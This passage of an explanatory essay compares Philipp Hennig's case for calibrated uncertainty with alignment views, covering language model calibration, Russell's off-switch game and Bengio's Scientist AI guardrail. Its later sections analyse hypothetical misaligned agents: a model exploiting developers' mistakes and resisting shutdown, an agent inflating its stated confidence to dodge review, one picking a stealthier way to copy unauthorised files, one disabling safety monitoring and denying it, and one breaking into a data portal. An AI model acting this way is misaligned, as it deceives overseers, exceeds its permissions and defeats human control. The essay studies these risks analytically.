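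Simpler methods may also produce useful uncertainty estimates. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases kept out of training to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that ensembles can themselves approximate Bayesian inference, and that training several copies of a very large model is expensive. They add that conformal prediction's guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and images from a new camera might not. But the 2024 position paper calls it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform ensembles. In the 2021 tests, ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than the basic Laplace method on MNIST and SVHN and worse on the two CIFAR datasets.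 This objection is a problem for Bayesian deep learning but not for Hennig's general case for uncertainty estimates, because the hospital can use whichever method works best.

The hardest objection to answer is that, as section 1 describes, a model may be wrong in a way that it can't represent and that more data won't fix. Jeremias Knoblauch presented partial remedies at Dagstuhl, such as giving the data less weight or using measures of error that are less sensitive to outliers. The 2024 position paper recommends averaging over several model structures. None of these methods adds a category for tattoos to a two-class mole classifier. Hennig concedes that calibration on real-world data is very hard to prove, so a hospital needs evidence from outside the model, such as regular comparisons of the model's probabilities with biopsy results.

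One Dagstuhl debate considered the motion that "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and clinical trials, where data are scarce and Bayesian methods are already useful. But language models now expose far more people to the problem of overconfidence than image classifiers do.

### Language models

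The 2024 position paper gives an early example in which two chatbots were asked to identify a chemical formula and state their confidence. The substance was sulfuric acid, but Bing Chat answered osmium tetroxide with 100% confidence, and Llama 2 gave the same answer with 90%.

Calibration problems in language models arise partly from how developers train and test them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. A calibrated model can still make many false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can damage the calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning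 and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses scores higher. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can also reward models for sounding sure.

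Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 95%, the deduction is 19 points. An answer with probability c of being right earns c − 19(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 95%. The referral example has the same ratio of 19 to 1, because a correct decision there is 5 units better than a referral and a wrong one is 95 units worse.

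Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible. This rewards calibration on the training questions but doesn't guarantee it on different ones.

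The confidence that models express in ordinary language is still a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would often be misled. The study looked at hedges the models offered unprompted, so asking them for a percentage might work better.

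Many of these errors came from unclear questions. When a question left out what it referred to, the models usually asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first.

Such questions don't fit the old division of uncertainty into noise and ignorance. Michael Kirchhof and two colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Position*, argue that this division doesn't work for chatbots. An ambiguous question looks like noise, because more training data won't reveal what the user meant, but the chatbot can remove the uncertainty by asking. They also show that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from ignorance, conflict in much simpler cases. For example, only two models for classifying a mole might remain plausible, one giving a 100% probability that it is harmless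 and the other a 100% probability that it is malignant. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models left.

Kirchhof and colleagues want chatbots to detect missing information, ask follow-up questions and explain in words what they are unsure about. They accept that numerical estimates remain useful for more structured tasks. For example, a referral rule still needs a number, even if the system also explains why it is unsure.

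The problem becomes harder when a language model carries out a task over many steps as an agent. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) warns that false statements can grow into larger errors over repeated steps and become harder for people to catch. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time. Reporting 99% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated but would still give a misleading impression of how likely the whole task is to succeed.

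Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, find that most research still tests single questions and answers. They call for methods that track uncertainty through a whole interaction, and for benchmarks detailed enough to test those methods. Hennig and colleagues proposed something similar in 2015 for chains of numerical programs. An agent's uncertainty is harder to track because it can also fall when the agent looks something up or asks the user.

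## How the argument compares with alignment-focused views of AI risk

Hennig has said little in public about the harms of AI. His remark about AI's "not always a positive role", quoted in section 1, comes from the announcement of his directorship (Tübingen AI Center, 2026). He doesn't name a harm there, and goes straight on to say that Europe is "on the backfoot" in AI.

Hennig has said more about what researchers owe the public. Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) describes the weeks when activists occupied a Tübingen lecture hall to protest against the AI campus. They objected to its work with companies such as Amazon and wanted more openness, especially about possible weapons research. When Hennig arrived to give a lecture, he invited the protesters in to talk in front of his students. He admits that the researchers had "never made an effort" to tell the town what they were doing. He writes that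 explaining oneself in public is painful but worth it, and that students now face the question of what kind of world they want to build with AI.

In the Metacast interview, Hennig says that his late supervisor MacKay, who was quick to call out salesmanship and profit-driven research, would find a lot to criticise in how the field has developed. When the host asks about algorithms as intelligent agents, Hennig talks about how little computing they can spend on each decision. Rauch's portrait mentions racist image recognition and fatal self-driving car accidents, but those examples come from the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar. Hennig's Bluesky posts from November 2024 to September 2025 are about research, conferences and jobs.

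Hennig appears to have said nothing publicly about losing control of AI, about superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people), or about pauses or regulation, and he doesn't appear to have signed an open letter on these subjects. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who argue about these risks, signed an open letter in October 2025. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable" and has public support. Their arguments and Hennig's are relevant to each other, but he hasn't joined a debate with them.

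### Good knowledge and bad aims

People who hold the alignment-focused view worry that an AI system could understand the world well, know the limits of its knowledge, and still pursue the wrong aim. An "aim" here means a result that the system's actions reliably tend to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings or consciousness.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how ordinary training might produce such a system. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to them, but they sometimes misjudge it. A model that can predict their judgements can earn more reward by exploiting their mistakes. It may also learn goals that earned reward in training but differ from what the developers intended, and carry them into new situations. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and no interruptions. A capable system with the wrong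 goal would therefore have a reason to acquire resources, avoid being switched off, and behave well while people are checking it. The paper presents this as a serious risk from future systems, not a certainty.

A simpler case is a hospital that trains an agent to reduce the waiting times in its records. The agent could do this by registering patients an hour after they arrive. Its forecasts of the recorded times might be perfectly calibrated even though patients would wait as long as before.

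Hennig's premises are that data and computing power are finite and that a machine should keep track of the resulting errors. They don't cover the case of a machine that pursues the wrong aims. He mostly discusses algorithms whose goal somebody else has fixed, such as finding the area under a curve, where there is no concern that the algorithm will pursue a different goal. Russell and Bengio also want machines to represent uncertainty, but they use it to address the problem of aims.

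### Russell's off switch

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective that it assumes is right. He wants machines to aim at what people want while remaining unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, works out what this would mean for a robot with an off switch.

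The robot can take a proposed action at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let a person decide whether to allow the action or press the switch.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

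If the person knows what the action is worth and stops it when it is bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The veto removes a 40% chance of losing 10, which accounts for the difference of 4. In general, if U is the unknown worth of the action, waiting for such a person yields the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U or 0, though a robot that is already certain of U gains nothing by waiting.

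One objection is that people make mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot assigns probability p to the action being good. Waiting is then worth 10p − 10e, and acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). The robot should wait only if the person is less likely to decide wrongly than the action is to be bad (e < 1 − p). The table assumes the person is wrong 10% of the time.

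| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | wait |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | either |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | act |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | act |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a dilemma in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. Russell and his co-authors had already made their result conditional on the person being "not too irrational", and they recommend an "appropriate level" of uncertainty rather than as much as possible.

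Choosing that level is largely a calibration problem. If a robot is 99% sure that an action is good when the evidence supports only 80%, it acts at once and gets 6 on average, instead of the 7 it would get by waiting. Hennig's general case for honest error estimates therefore supports Russell's design, although Hennig hasn't applied it to human preferences. The wrong-model problem from section 1 also applies here. If the robot's prior leaves out what the person wants, more observation can make it confident in a wrong answer. A broader prior helps, but no one can be sure that it is broad enough.

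A deeper difficulty is that the game assumes the robot already aims at the person's good and lacks only information about it. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that aim in a large neural network, whose aims come out of training. Russell can fairly reply that he is describing how people should build machines, not how they build them now. Even so, uncertainty about human wishes is only part of the solution, because developers must first produce a system that acts on those wishes.

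### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio would rather not give AI systems goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by working out what those theories imply. Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly.

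A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, whether or not it is true. Training a chatbot to imitate or please people encourages it to repeat popular mistakes. A Scientist AI should instead estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and separately how likely people are to make it.

It would also avoid betting everything on its favourite theory. Suppose someone asks whether a proposed action would cause serious harm. A theory with a probability of 70% puts the risk at 1%, and a rival theory with a probability of 30% puts it at 90%. The answer should be

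0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 ≈ 0.28.

A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%. Averaging over the theories guards against this overconfidence, as Bayesian deep learning does by averaging over a network's weights.

Critics can object that people want AI to do things as well as answer questions. Companies that sell agents have little reason to switch to a system that only predicts. Anyone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having another program take that action.

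Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail around an agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a limit of 5%, it would block the action above, whatever the agent reported. This can work even if the agent is dishonest, as long as the guardrail's risk estimates are accurate. It answers only part of the objection, because developers can still decide not to use a guardrail, which is a problem for law and politics.

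The guardrail would also face Hennig's problem of unfinished computation. No computer can consider every theory that fits the data, so the guardrail has to approximate. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities. An operator would still want to know how far off they are today, because a reported risk of 1% is no use if the approximation could be off by 20 percentage points. Hennig's methods estimate this kind of error for much smaller calculations.

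### Where the arguments disagree

Hennig's argument fits failures caused by ignorance. A mole classifier that is overconfident about a tattoo lacks information, and a doctor who sees a confidence score that reflects this can step in. The hospital agent that registers patients late may not lack any information. Russell brings the two cases closer by treating the right aim as another unknown, which the machine should estimate from what people say and do. That works if the machine would act differently once it had this information. Staff can test this by explaining what they want. If the agent then stops registering patients late, ignorance was probably the cause, but if it finds another way to improve the records, its aim is the problem. The test can still mislead, since an agent might comply only while staff are watching.

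It is also unclear how far people can trust a capable system's reported confidence. In a numerical solver, the uncertainty estimate comes from a formula that researchers can inspect, and the solver gets no reward for a narrow error bar. In a language model, stated confidence is another output shaped by training. Suppose a hospital reviews every answer with a confidence below 95%. An agent that has learned to avoid reviews could simply report 96%. Developers can catch this by testing calibration on questions with known answers, but they can't test it where nobody can check the answer. Good test results also prove little if the agent can tell the test from real use.

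An uncertainty estimate that a separate program computes from the network, such as a Laplace approximation, is probably harder for the agent to manipulate. But it measures how much uncertainty the training data leave about the answer, so it may correctly show almost no uncertainty about a plan that nobody wanted.

Better uncertainty estimates might make a system with the wrong goals more effective. Hennig wants algorithms to use their uncertainty to choose the next experiment, to stop at the right time and to put computing power where it helps most, and these abilities are useful for almost any goal. For example, suppose an agent is trying to copy files it has no right to, and it can use a quick method with a 30% chance of alerting staff or a slow one with a 5% chance. An overconfident agent that puts both risks at 1% picks the quick method. A well-calibrated agent picks the slow one, which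 cuts its chance of being caught from 30% to 5%.

An uncertainty estimate adds a check if it goes to a person or a separate guardrail with the power to stop the action, but if only the agent uses it, it mainly makes the agent more skilled, whatever its aims. That is not a good reason to prefer overconfident machines, which cause accidents even when their aims are fine.

### Two hypothetical cases

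*KI außer Kontrolle?* (roughly, "AI out of control?"), a September 2026 article in the German magazine 1E9, describes AI systems that hack, deceive and lie in ways their developers didn't intend. Whether an uncertainty estimate would help depends on the case.

Suppose a company tells an agent to make a slow program run faster. The agent takes this as permission to switch off some safety monitoring that slows the program down. When staff later ask, the agent denies it.

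The agent needs to be uncertain about what the instruction allows. Estimating whether the change will work technically doesn't help, because the agent may be right about that. If not having to ask is worth 1 unit of benefit and an unwanted change to the monitoring does 100 units of harm, the agent should act without asking only when the probability that the change is unwanted is below about 1%. Even an agent that is 97% sure of its permission should ask. Russell's kind of uncertainty could prevent the problem if the agent has misread its instructions, but it makes no difference if the agent has learned to finish tasks whatever the staff want.

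The false denial is harder to deal with. The agent may have no reliable record of its earlier steps, in which case it could prompt staff to check by admitting that it isn't sure. But if it has the record and denies the change anyway, any confidence it reports is as unreliable as the denial. A log that the agent can't edit would help in both cases. So would a separate guardrail of the kind Bengio proposes, if it recognised the change as risky before the agent made it.

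Now suppose an agent is collecting health statistics for a researcher, and breaks into another organisation's data portal to get them.

An agent that better estimates which way of getting in will work could carry out this breach faster. Estimating whether it has permission to enter might stop it, but only if the agent, or the software around it, must leave the decision to a person when permission is in doubt. That person also needs to know whose portal it is. In the off-switch game, the robot gains from waiting because the person knows what the action is worth, but a researcher who sees only a request to open one more web page lacks that knowledge and might well approve it.
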